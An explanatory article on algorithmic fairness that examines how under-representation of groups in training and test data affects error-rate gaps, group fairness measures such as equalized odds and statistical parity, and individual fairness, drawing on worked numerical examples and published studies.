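# Representation Bias and the Reliability of Group Fairness Measures

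## What are representation bias, disparate mistreatment and individual fairness?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to a class, such as "accept" or "reject" for a job application, or "disease" or "no disease" for a scan. Most classifiers come from machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a rule to past examples with known answers. Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use classifiers in decisions about people, and the field of algorithmic fairness studies whether classifiers treat those people fairly.

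The most common way to check whether a classifier is fair is to audit it by group. The auditor picks a protected attribute, such as sex or race, computes a statistic for each group and compares the results. Such a statistic is called a group fairness measure. The classifier learns from training data, and the auditor computes the statistic on separate test data. Problems arise when either dataset includes few people from one group. In that case, some researchers recommend individual fairness, which compares people in pairs.

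### Error rates in a small hiring example

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, survey the many definitions of fairness and illustrate them with an invented set of twelve job applicants, five women and seven men. Each applicant has a true label (hire or reject) and a score between 0 and 1 from the classifier, which accepts anyone scoring 0.5 or more. An applicant is "qualified" if their true label is hire. The confusion matrix for each group counts the applicants with each of the four combinations of true label and prediction.

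| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted (true positives) | 1 | 3 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives) | 2 | 2 |
| Unqualified but accepted (false positives) | 1 | 1 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 1 | 1 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Base rate | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
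| Share accepted | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The TPR is the share of qualified people the classifier accepts, and the FPR is the share of unqualified people it accepts. The base rate is the share of the group who are qualified. An error-rate gap is the difference between two groups' TPRs or FPRs. Here the TPR gap is 27 percentage points and the FPR gap is zero.

Accuracy mixes all of these together:

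accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR)

For the women that is 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40. Two groups with the same TPR and FPR can therefore differ in accuracy because their base rates differ. An auditor who wants to know which kinds of mistakes affect each group has to look at the error rates separately.

### Disparate mistreatment, and measures that ignore the true label

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, gave the name disparate mistreatment to a difference between groups in misclassification rates. Write Y for the true label (1 or 0), Ŷ for the prediction and A for the group (0 for women, 1 for men), and read the vertical bar as "among people with". In its simplest form, a classifier avoids disparate mistreatment if

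P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 1)

so that errors of any kind are equally common in both groups. The definition also has four narrower versions. Two of them count errors among people with a given true label, which yields the FPR and the false negative rate (1 − TPR). The other two count errors among people with a given prediction: the false discovery rate is the share of accepted people who were unqualified, and the false omission rate is the share of rejected people who were qualified. In the hiring example half of the accepted women were unqualified, against a quarter of the accepted men.

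Equalized odds is the requirement that both TPR and FPR match:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equal opportunity is the y = 1 half of equalized odds, so it requires only equal TPRs. Makhlouf and colleagues list disparate mistreatment as another name for equalized odds, a narrower meaning than Zafar and colleagues gave the term.

Which rate matters depends on whom a mistake harms. Zafar and colleagues suggest equal false positive rates for pretrial risk assessment, where a false positive can send an innocent person to jail, and equal false negative rates for loans, where a false negative turns away someone who deserved the money. An auditor has to choose among the five rates because a classifier that makes mistakes generally cannot equalize all of them when base rates differ. But a single rate can miss a large disparity. Makhlouf and colleagues construct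 a hiring case in which equal opportunity holds even though the classifier accepts 94 unqualified men and no unqualified women.

Statistical parity is a different sort of group measure. It requires equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The formula does not include the true label, Y. The classifier in the example fails, accepting 40% of women and 57% of men. But a perfect classifier would fail too, since it would accept exactly the qualified people, who are 60% of the women and 71% of the men. Ignoring the true label is a weakness if the labels are right, but it is the main appeal if they record years of prejudiced hiring decisions. Zafar and colleagues accept that comparing acceptance rates (they use the legal term "disparate impact") suits cases where nobody can trust the historical labels.

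### Representation bias and two kinds of shortage

The definition of representation bias that later surveys borrow comes from Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*. Their starting point is the development sample, all the data that a team gathers to build and test a classifier. Representation bias occurs when that sample under-represents part of the population and the classifier then works poorly for some of the people on whom it is used. They describe three ways to get there:

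- The team samples the wrong population. Data that represent Boston well may represent Indianapolis badly.
- The group is rare in the right population. Pregnant people may be 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, so even a perfect sample contains few of them.
- The sampling is uneven. Records of an infectious disease may cover only the patients ill enough for someone to screen them.

The second route, unlike the others, does not involve bad sampling. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Representation Bias in Data* that random sampling does not help a group that is already a minority in the population. *Shedding light on underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in machine learning* (2023) distinguishes sample size bias, where groups appear at their population shares but the sample is too small, from underrepresentation bias, where the shares themselves are off. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022)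 similarly distinguish two meanings of "representative": a sample can mirror the population, or it can cover every kind of case well enough to learn from. A sample that mirrors the population may contain too few cases of some kinds to learn from.

It is clearer to use "representation bias" only when a group's share of the data is smaller than its share of the population on which the classifier will be used, and "rarity" when the data contain few members of the group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people contains about 50 of its members, which is rarity without representation bias. If the sampling reaches them at only a fifth of the proper rate, the sample contains about 10, and the group has both problems. A group that makes up 30% of the population but only 10% of a data set of a million has representation bias, yet there are still 100,000 members to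 learn from and measure. Its low share shows that the sampling went wrong, but how precisely anyone can measure its error rate depends on the number of members in the data.

The number of people from a group in a dataset matters for both training and testing. In a loan example, Suresh and Guttag split 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for tuning and 300 for testing. With that split, a group with 50 people in the sample would have roughly 30 in training and 15 in testing. The model would have few examples of the group to learn from, and its performance on the group would be measured on even fewer.

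A shortage of training data from one group changes the classifier. If it learns from only 30 people in that group, it may well be worse for the group, and it will misjudge people whether or not anyone audits it. The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) delete growing portions of the minority group from the training set and track accuracy and fairness measures as the group shrinks.

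A shortage in the test data does not change the classifier, but it limits how precisely the auditor can measure its performance. The hiring example has only three qualified women. If the classifier had accepted one more of them, the women's TPR would have been 0.67 instead of 0.33, and the gap would have reversed. Auditors express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, such as 95%. For one success in three, the standard exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

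A group can be underrepresented in the training data, the test data, or both. A firm might train a classifier on badly skewed records, then buy a large, balanced test set that lets it measure the classifier's poor performance accurately. A small hospital might buy a classifier trained on millions of patients but have only forty patients from some minority to test it on. Even if the classifier were excellent, the hospital would struggle to show that it worked well for that minority.

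When test data for a group are scarce, an overall score can also hide a high error rate for that group. Suresh and Guttag note that images of dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% of IJB-A, two common face benchmarks. Makhlouf and colleagues cite an investigation of commercial gender classifiers that found error rates as high as 34.7% for this group, against at most 0.8% for light-skinned men. On a benchmark where the group is 4.4% of the images, an error rate of 34.7% adds only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. Reporting each group's error rate separately fixes that problem, though it also shows how few images each rate is based on.

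Both shortages differ from measurement bias, in which the features or labels are inaccurate, possibly more so for one group. More data of the same kind can fix a shortage but not inaccurate labels. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two imagined cases. In the first, a medical researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women, and adding more women's records improves it. In the second, a colleague finds that a hiring model rates women poorly, but adding more women's records doesn't help, because the labels in both the old and new records are human ratings that undervalue women.

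### Individual fairness

Matching error rates across groups does not guarantee that similar people get similar decisions. Zafar and colleagues give an example with three men and three women, where a classifier decides whether police should stop each of them on suspicion of carrying a weapon. One of their hypothetical classifiers misses half of the armed people and stops every unarmed person in each group, so its error rates are the same for men and women. But it stops an unarmed woman and not an armed man, even though both have a suspicious bulge in their clothing and are far from any crime scene.

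Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions. The best-known version, which Makhlouf and colleagues take from a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, is

D(M(i), M(j)) ≤ d(i, j), for every pair of people i and j

- M(i) is the classifier's output for person i, expressed as probabilities: say, 0.8 for "accept" and 0.2 for "reject".
- D measures how far apart two such outputs are. With two possible outcomes, the difference between the acceptance probabilities will do.
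- d(i, j) is the similarity metric, the rule for how alike two people are for the decision at hand. Zero means that they are the same in every respect that ought to count.

The formula requires that two people's predictions differ by no more than the people themselves do. It includes neither the true label nor group membership.

To measure the distance between job applicants, Makhlouf and colleagues suggest averaging the differences in education level and job experience, each divided by the largest difference in the data (5 and 8 here). Among the twelve applicants, one woman has education level 12, eight years of experience and a score of 0.5, and one man has level 10, two years and a score of 0.3. Their distance is (2/5 + 6/8) / 2 = 0.575. Their scores differ by only 0.2, which is less than that distance, so the pair satisfies individual fairness. Another woman and man violate it because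 both have level 11 and three years, which puts them at distance zero, but she scores 0.2 and he scores 0.8.

The second pair violates individual fairness even though the confusion matrix counts both predictions as correct, since the woman's true label is "reject" and the man's is "hire". The man may have some merit that education and experience do not capture, in which case the metric is too crude, or the labels may be prejudiced. Checking the inequality does not show which explanation is right, and the result depends on the metric d. Somebody has to decide how far a master's degree separates two applicants with equal experience, and no value is obviously right.

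A narrower check, the attribute-flip test, avoids most of that work by changing only the protected attribute and checking whether the prediction changes. Makhlouf and colleagues discuss the underlying requirement under the name causal discrimination. Their data contain a natural example, in which the classifier accepts a man but rejects a woman who is also 26 and married and has the same education and experience.

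Individual fairness can be satisfied despite a large disparity between groups, which is the reverse of the problem in the police example. In another of the survey's invented cases, every pair satisfies the inequality, but with a cut-off of 0.6 the employer hires all three men and only one of the three women. Two of the women are just below the cut-off, at 0.58 and 0.55, and one of the men is just above it, at 0.61.

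### The claim to test

Makhlouf and colleagues offer a decision diagram for choosing between definitions of fairness, based partly on which flaws an auditor suspects in the data. When there is representation bias, they argue, a classifier will often perform worse on under-represented groups, and this disparity may make group measures unreliable, especially measures of disparate mistreatment. They say individual notions "can assess fairness more reliably", provided that measurement bias is unlikely.

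The proviso matters because similarity between people can be judged only as well as the recorded features allow. If an auditor suspects historical or measurement bias, the survey's discussion advises against both individual notions and label-based group measures, and recommends statistical parity. A summary table in the survey agrees for historical bias but attaches a warning to statistical parity for measurement bias. For representation bias, the table warns against every group measure, including statistical parity, and recommends the attribute-flip requirement, the Dwork inequality and counterfactual fairness, which tests whether the prediction would have differed had the same person belonged to another group.

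The argument's conclusion that the measurement is unreliable does not follow from its premise that the classifier really does serve the scarce group worse. The survey defines representation bias as a shortage in the training data. If a classifier misses more qualified women because it learned from few of them, a TPR gap that reflects this is an accurate measurement. To show that the measurement is unreliable, the argument needs a further premise, such as a shortage in the test data as well, or an auditor who treats the gap as evidence of a cause that the gap cannot identify.

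Makhlouf and colleagues caution that the diagram can mislead anyone who reads it "very categorically", that some of its questions are hard to answer in practice, and that it should never override the particulars of a case. They offer no experiment to support the claim. The survey's examples are small invented tables that illustrate definitions, and none compares how reliable group and individual measures remain as a group becomes scarcer.

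## Why does a classifier often do worse on under-represented groups?

The claim under test depends on the premise that a classifier tends to serve a group worse when that group is scarce in the training data. One reason to expect this is that training algorithms are designed to minimize average error, and a large group counts for more in that average than a small one. Another is that if the small group needs a rule of its own, the algorithm has few examples from which to learn it. However, in some recent experiments, deleting most or all of a group from the training data made little difference, so the premise holds only under certain conditions.

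### One cut-off for two groups

Suppose a classifier has one feature, x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. It might be the level of a protein in the blood, where disease sets in at a higher level in one group. The true label is positive above 0.5 in the majority, which makes up 90% of the data, and above 0.7 in the minority. Group membership is not an input to the classifier, so it has to use a single cut-off c and label everyone above it positive.

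The best cut-off must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, since outside that range a move towards it corrects mistakes in both groups. Inside the range, majority members between 0.5 and c are false negatives, and minority members between c and 0.7 are false positives:

total error = 0.9 × (c − 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.7 − c) = 0.8c − 0.38

The total rises with c, so the best cut-off is 0.5. Raising it would correct one minority mistake for every nine new majority mistakes.

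| | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority error rate | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Minority error rate | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Minority FPR | 28.6% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Total error if the minority is 10% of the data | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Total error if the minority is 40% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Total error if the minority is 60% | 12% | 10% | 8% |

At 0.5, the classifier makes no errors on the majority. It misclassifies 20% of the minority, all as false positives. Since 70% of the minority are truly negative, the minority's FPR is 0.2/0.7 = 2/7, or 28.6%. Neither group has false negatives, so the TPR is 100% in both, and an auditor who checked only equal opportunity would find no gap.

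As c moves right from 0.5 to 0.7, the total error changes by 1 − 2m per unit, where m is the minority's share of the data. The best cut-off is therefore 0.5 when the minority makes up less than half of the data and 0.7 when it makes up more. At exactly half, every cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 is equally good. The best cut-off jumps because all mistakes count equally. Many training algorithms instead penalise a mistake more heavily the further the person is from the cut-off. If the penalty is proportional to that distance, the best cut-off is 0.5 + 0.2m, which is 0.52 for a 10% minority and 0.6 for an even split. It then moves gradually as the minority's share grows, though the majority still has more influence on it.

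In both versions, the minority's errors depend only on the groups' shares, so a hundred times as many records in the same proportions would not change them. Giving minority members extra weight in training works like raising their share, but no single cut-off suits both groups. With a weight above nine, the cut-off in the original version moves to 0.7, and the classifier then misses 40% of the majority's positives.

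### Separate rules and small samples

A classifier that is allowed to use group membership can apply a cut-off of 0.5 to the majority and 0.7 to the minority and make no mistakes, whatever each group's share of the population. But it has to learn the 0.7 from minority examples alone. If it puts each group's cut-off halfway between the highest negative and the lowest positive in that group's training data, the expected error for a group with n examples is about 1/(2(n + 1)). In a training set of 100 people, ten of them from the minority, that is about 4.5% for the minority and 0.5% for the majority. In a training set of 10,000 people, the minority's share is still 10%, but it has 1,000 examples and its error falls to about 0.05%. Real labels are noisier than these, so a real classifier would need many more examples to do as well.

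Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a general formula for how a group's error depends on sample size:

error for group g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

- n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups together.
- σ_g and τ_g set how much the group's error depends on each of those numbers.
- p and q set how quickly the error falls as the numbers grow.
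- δ_g is the error that remains however much data there is.

If each group has its own classifier, examples from other groups do not help and τ_g is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction, and the model handles this correctly, σ_g is zero and it makes no difference which group the examples come from. Most cases lie in between. Rolf and colleagues give an example in which two groups share every coefficient of a linear model except the intercept. The model can use both groups' data to estimate the shared coefficients, but estimating the group's intercept adds about 1/n_g of the unavoidable squared error. That is an extra 10% with ten examples from the group and an extra 0.1% with a thousand.

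Rolf and colleagues then fitted the formula to five data sets, and the results differed widely. One task was to tell whether the subject of a photo moves by air or by land, with animals and vehicles as the groups. Adding images of one group barely reduced the other's error, while quadrupling a group's own images roughly halved its error. For book reviews, online courses and Adult, a data set of incomes from the 1994 US census, the total number of examples mattered more. In the fit for women in Adult, the term for the number of women never exceeds about 0.6 percentage points. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the individual estimates, because quite different values can fit the same data. The fits also start at 50 to 2,500 examples per group, so they can't be relied on for very small groups.

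The formula implies that sampling a small group above its share of the population can improve even overall accuracy, because the first few hundred examples from a group help more than the next few hundred. If p = 1 and the groups differ only in size, overall accuracy is highest when a group that is 10% of the population makes up 25% of the training data.

The formula leaves out the majority's influence on a shared rule. In the cut-off example, the minority's 20% error would have to be part of δ_g, since more data in the same proportions does not reduce it. But δ_g is a constant, and this error disappears once the minority makes up more than half of the data.

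Giving a model access to group membership does not always help a small group either. When Rolf and colleagues added it to the features, the smallest groups sometimes lost more accuracy, probably because the model then had to learn group-specific parts from very few examples.

### Error rates in speech and face recognition

Speech recognition is likely to show these effects because accents change which sounds correspond to which words. If one speaker pronounces "pen" the way another pronounces "pin", the same sound has a different correct transcription for each, much as an x of 0.6 has different correct labels in the two groups above. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites the best-known result, from 2020, in which five commercial systems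 had average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap persisted when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it came from the systems' models of sound rather than the speakers' choice of words.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared four commercial speech recognition systems on recordings from Washington State. All the speakers were native English speakers, and they read words from a list, each in the same phrase, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain the differences.

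| Word error rate | Caucasian American | African American | Yakama | ChicanX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

Many errors coincided with particular vowels, such as those in "pin" and "pen" or "cot" and "caught". Scott and colleagues conclude that training data should include more varied speech. This fits the usual view in the field. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, treats demographic under-representation in training data as a basic source of bias. But Scott and colleagues did not measure how much speech from each group the companies had used for training, so they cannot show that a shortage caused the gaps. They also had only four speakers per group and tested the systems as they were in 2022. The gaps are less uniform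 than Scott and colleagues suggest, since IBM's system did equally badly for African American and Caucasian American speakers.

Police face recognition in the UK has shown much larger relative gaps. The National Physical Laboratory tested a tool that compares images of suspects with custody photos. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports false positive identification rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that these figures came from a lower setting of the tool, and that the Home Office says it has since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias. If the setting is a match threshold that applies to everyone, the case resembles the single cut-off, where most of the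 mistakes fall on groups with higher scores. A shortage of Black women's faces in the training data could plausibly explain the gap, but neither report describes that data, so these figures can't confirm it.

### Deleting a group from the training data

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested the effect of under-representation directly, using eight combinations of data set and protected attribute. The researchers deleted 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data and kept everything else fixed, including the test data. They repeated each experiment ten times and never gave the classifier the protected attribute as a feature. The table shows the average TPR gap (advantaged group minus disadvantaged group). The models are logistic regression for the first six rows and neural networks for the two sets of medical images.

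| Data set and attribute | Prediction | 0% deleted | 20% | 80% | 100% | How well other features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | High income | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | High income | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | No reoffending | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | Low crime rate | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
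| Folktables, race | Employment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| German, age | Good credit | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| NIH, gender | Disease on chest X-ray | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | Tumour on skin image | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

In most rows, the results barely change as members of a group are removed from the training data. In Folktables, the classifier did as well for non-white people when it was trained without any as when it was trained on the full data. Removing a group completely significantly widened only two gaps, those for gender in Adult and in the NIH X-rays, and it narrowed the gap for marital status in Adult.

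The last column measures how well a model trained to recognise the group can do so from the other features. It is the probability that the model ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All three significant changes occurred where group membership can be predicted almost perfectly from the other features. That makes sense, because a classifier can learn something specific to a group only if it can tell from the features who is in it. However, another type of model significantly narrowed the gap in COMPAS, where membership is much harder to predict.

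In the Adult dataset, deleting a group from the training data lowered the TPR for women but raised it for unmarried people. Without women in the training data, their TPR fell from 0.53 to 0.41, and from 0.54 to 0.34 with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). One likely reason is that Adult records some people as "wife", a category that doesn't appear in training data containing only men. Deleting 80% of the women did little harm, but that still left more than 2,000, which is plenty for a simple model. For unmarried people, complete deletion raised the TPR from 0.29 to 0.37. Only 7% of them have high incomes, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained on both groups probably learns to label unmarried people as high earners less often, a pattern that a model trained only on married people can't learn.

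Some of the flat rows are weaker evidence than others. The German test sets contain about 100 people each, of whom roughly 11 are both young and creditworthy, and the gap varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of up to 0.13, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. The TPR gap also leaves out false positives, the only errors in the cut-off example. The researchers also measured the gap in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the share of negatives that the classifier gets right. That gap was mostly flat too, but in the skin images it moved from −0.01 to 0.03 when they deleted just 20% of the dark-skinned patients.

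Wrong labels had a far larger effect. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult's training data as low earners widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, the same gap as removing every woman from the data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* concludes that the field overemphasises under-representation in training, but warns against using this result as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

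### When one rule fits both groups

The cut-off example would give the same flat results if both groups needed the same cut-off. If the label is positive above 0.5 in both groups, 0.5 is the best cut-off for any mixture of them, including one with no minority members. More generally, a group's share should matter little if people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in both groups and the majority's data cover the range of features found in the minority. Without the second condition, a rule may be untested for part of the minority. For example, a rule learned from people aged 20 to 50 may be right for everyone, but those data don't test it at 80. Even when one rule fits both groups, their error rates can differ, as in COMPAS, where the gap stayed at about 0.17 throughout.

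In a chapter of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that first appeared as a joint paper in 2023, Baumann (2025) distinguishes between data that omit members of a group at random and data that omit them selectively. A random shortage alone is "not sufficient to create disparities", though it may worsen existing ones. A selective shortage can create disparities by itself, for example when only members with low incomes made it into the data. The chapter presents a program for generating artificial data, in which each person's label depends on their resources, chance and perhaps their neighbourhood. With the bias settings at zero, the equation for the label is the same for both groups, so deleting members at random leaves the same rule to be learned. The program's own under-sampling option instead keeps the group members with the fewest resources. Group membership is then associated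 with low resources in the data, and a classifier without a record of resources may use membership, or a feature related to it, as a substitute.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a model's internal representations to tell in advance which situation a classifier is in. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer makes the prediction from those numbers. The last layer can learn from either group if people with the same true label have similar representations in both, but it needs examples from each group if the representations differ.

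The researchers' simplest test used images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green, and a network trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They varied the share of red images in the final stage of training from 0% to 100%, keeping the total number of images fixed. Accuracy on red images hardly changed, since colour is irrelevant to the task. When they instead reduced the share of digits above 5, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply. The network has to recognise an 8 to classify it as even, and training on images of 2s does little to help it do that.

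The same contrast appeared in medical images. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not that stage of training had included any, but a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source. Across the data sets, the more the representations of two groups differed, the more their shares of the data at that stage affected accuracy. Two common explanations, a group's scarcity in the earlier training data and the model's low initial accuracy on it, did not reliably predict whether more examples would help the group.

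Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit for the case in which only the last layer changes. Write ε for the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of representations, among people with the same label. If two training sets differ only in the groups' shares, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.05 and no change in overall accuracy, the group's accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points. A large ε allows a large effect but does not imply one. Estimates of ε also tend to be too high in small samples, which is a problem for under-represented groups.

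In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average accuracy within groups by about 3 percentage points. This is some evidence that demographic shares matter less in medical imaging than many people assume. But the comparison used coarse groups, and Alloula and colleagues point out that a model insensitive to the balance of white and non-white patients may still depend on the balance among the ethnic groups within "non-white".

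## What does an error-rate gap tell us when one group had little training data?

If a classifier makes more mistakes on a group because it learned from few of its members, the gap is still a correct finding about that classifier. But people rarely stop at the number itself. They use a gap for at least three purposes:

- to describe the classifier, by stating that it makes more mistakes of some kind on one group
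- to diagnose a cause, such as a shortage of training data, uninformative features or a poorly chosen model
- to predict how large the gap would be after retraining on better data.

When one group had little training data, an error-rate gap still describes how the model's error rates differ between groups. It is a less reliable predictor of later gaps, because the gap may change once the shortage ends. The gap is also harder to explain, because the shortage is one more possible cause and we cannot tell from the size of the gap which cause is responsible.

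The description can still be wrong if the test data include too few people or differ from the people on whom the classifier will be used. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that under selection bias, a comparison between groups may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the selection happened. For example, if a hospital's records include minority patients only when they are severely ill, a classifier may detect the disease easily in those records but miss milder cases in use. Its measured TPR for the minority would then be too high, however much training data it had.

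### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to separate the possible causes. Imagine training the same type of classifier many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. For people with a given set of features in a given group, there is a best prediction, the one that is right most often. Three quantities then determine the error:

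- Noise is how often even the best prediction is wrong.
- Bias is 1 if the majority vote of all those classifiers differs from the best prediction, and 0 if it does not. (This statistical sense of "bias" has nothing to do with prejudice.)
- Variance is how often a single classifier disagrees with the majority vote.

Averaging over everyone in a group, with suitable weights, gives

group error = noise + bias + variance

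gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

The same split works for overall error, the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR).

If 80% of minority applicants with a given set of features would repay a loan, the best prediction for them is "repay", which is wrong for 20% of them. If 70% of the classifiers predict "repay" and 30% predict "default", the majority vote matches the best prediction, so the bias is zero and the variance is 0.3. On average, a classifier is wrong for 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38% of these applicants. Variance accounts for 30 of those 38 points, and noise accounts for only 8 because the classifiers that predict "default" are right about the 20% who would default. If more data led every classifier to predict "repay", the error would fall to 20%.

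Chen and colleagues recommend more training examples if the groups differ mainly in variance, a more flexible model if they differ in bias, and additional features if they differ in noise. When the noise differs, a model can close the gap on average only by using new information or by adding bias or variance for some people.

A shortage of training data can appear as bias rather than variance. In the earlier example where one cut-off had to serve both groups, the minority's 20% error was all bias. There was no variance, because with plenty of data, training would produce the same cut-off every time, and there was no noise, because a rule that used group membership would have made no mistakes. The variance tends to rise when a group has few examples, but the bias can rise when the group makes up a small share of the data.

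A developer can estimate the variance by retraining on resampled data. Noise and bias are harder to tell apart, because nobody observes the best possible prediction. Chen and colleagues tried several methods of estimating the noise in Adult, a census dataset on incomes. One method gave a range of 0.1% to 4% for men, and another gave 10% to 19%. Both gave higher upper limits for men than for women, but the estimates differ too much to show how much of a gap is due to noise.

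An auditor also cannot infer the cause of an error-rate gap from the size of the group. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the data and Hispanic patients only 3.4%, yet the error was lowest for Hispanic patients. Small groups tended to have unusually high or unusually low error, which chance may partly explain.

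### Two learning curves with the same gap

A learning curve plots error against the number of training examples. It can help to predict the effect of more data without separating noise from bias. Chen and colleagues assume that once there are enough examples, the error for group a follows

error for group a ≈ α_a n_a^(−β_a) + δ_a

where n_a is the number of training examples from the group. This is the formula from Rolf and colleagues without its term for the total number of examples. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, at a rate set by β_a. The constant δ_a is a floor, made up of the noise and any bias that remains with unlimited data.

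Suppose the majority's error is 12.8% and will stay there, while the minority's error is 16% with 400 training examples. The gap is 3.2 points. Two different curves pass through that point:

steep curve: minority error = 0.12 + 0.8/√n

flat curve: minority error = 0.152 + 0.16/√n

| Minority training examples | Error, steep curve | Gap | Error, flat curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 7.2 | 16.8% | 4.0 |
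| 400 (now) | 16.0% | 3.2 | 16.0% | 3.2 |
| 1,600 | 14.0% | 1.2 | 15.6% | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 12.8% | 0.0 | 15.4% | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 12.0% | −0.8 | 15.2% | 2.4 |

On the steep curve, the gap disappears at 10,000 examples, after which the minority does slightly better than the majority. On the flat curve, 25 times as much data removes only about 0.6 points. We cannot tell which curve applies by testing today's classifier, even on a million people, because its error is 16% on both.

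A developer can tell the steep curve from the flat one by training on less data. With 100 of the 400 minority examples, the error would be 20% on the steep curve and 16.8% on the flat one. If the error above the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the floor equals twice the error at 400 examples minus the error at 100. This gives 2 × 16 − 20 = 12% for the steep curve and 2 × 16 − 16.8 = 15.2% for the flat one. An outside auditor who can only run the finished classifier cannot do this.

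This calculation, however, doubles any mistake in the measured 16% and depends heavily on the exponent β. Errors of 20% and 16% imply a floor of 12% if β is 1/2, but 14.7% if β is 1 and 6.3% if β is 1/4. The same two measurements are therefore consistent with a permanent gap of 1.9 points or with the minority's error eventually falling to half the majority's. Training at more intermediate sample sizes helps to estimate β, but Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is often hard to estimate because the shrinking term still dominates at practical sizes.

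They applied the method to the Adult dataset, using random forests that did not have sex as a feature. The FNR gap fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. In their main test, the FNR was 44.8% for women and 38.8% for men, a gap of 6 points. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gave a gap of about 4 points. The FPR was 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men, and the same extrapolation left this gap at about 8 points. More data can therefore shrink one of a classifier's gaps without shrinking another. The projected fall from 6 to 4 points is uncertain, since the women's FNR alone has a margin of error of ±6.4 points. The experiment also added men and women together, so it does not show the effect of adding only women.

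### Sample size bias and underrepresentation bias

Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, define two quantities that measure how much a gap depends on the training data:

sample size bias = gap after training on m examples − gap after training on unlimited examples

underrepresentation bias = gap after training with the given group shares − gap after training on equally many examples at the population's shares

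In practice, the largest available training set stands in for unlimited data. In the example above, if the majority's error stays constant, the sample size bias at 400 minority examples is 3.2 − (−0.8) = 4 points on the steep curve and 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8 points on the flat one.

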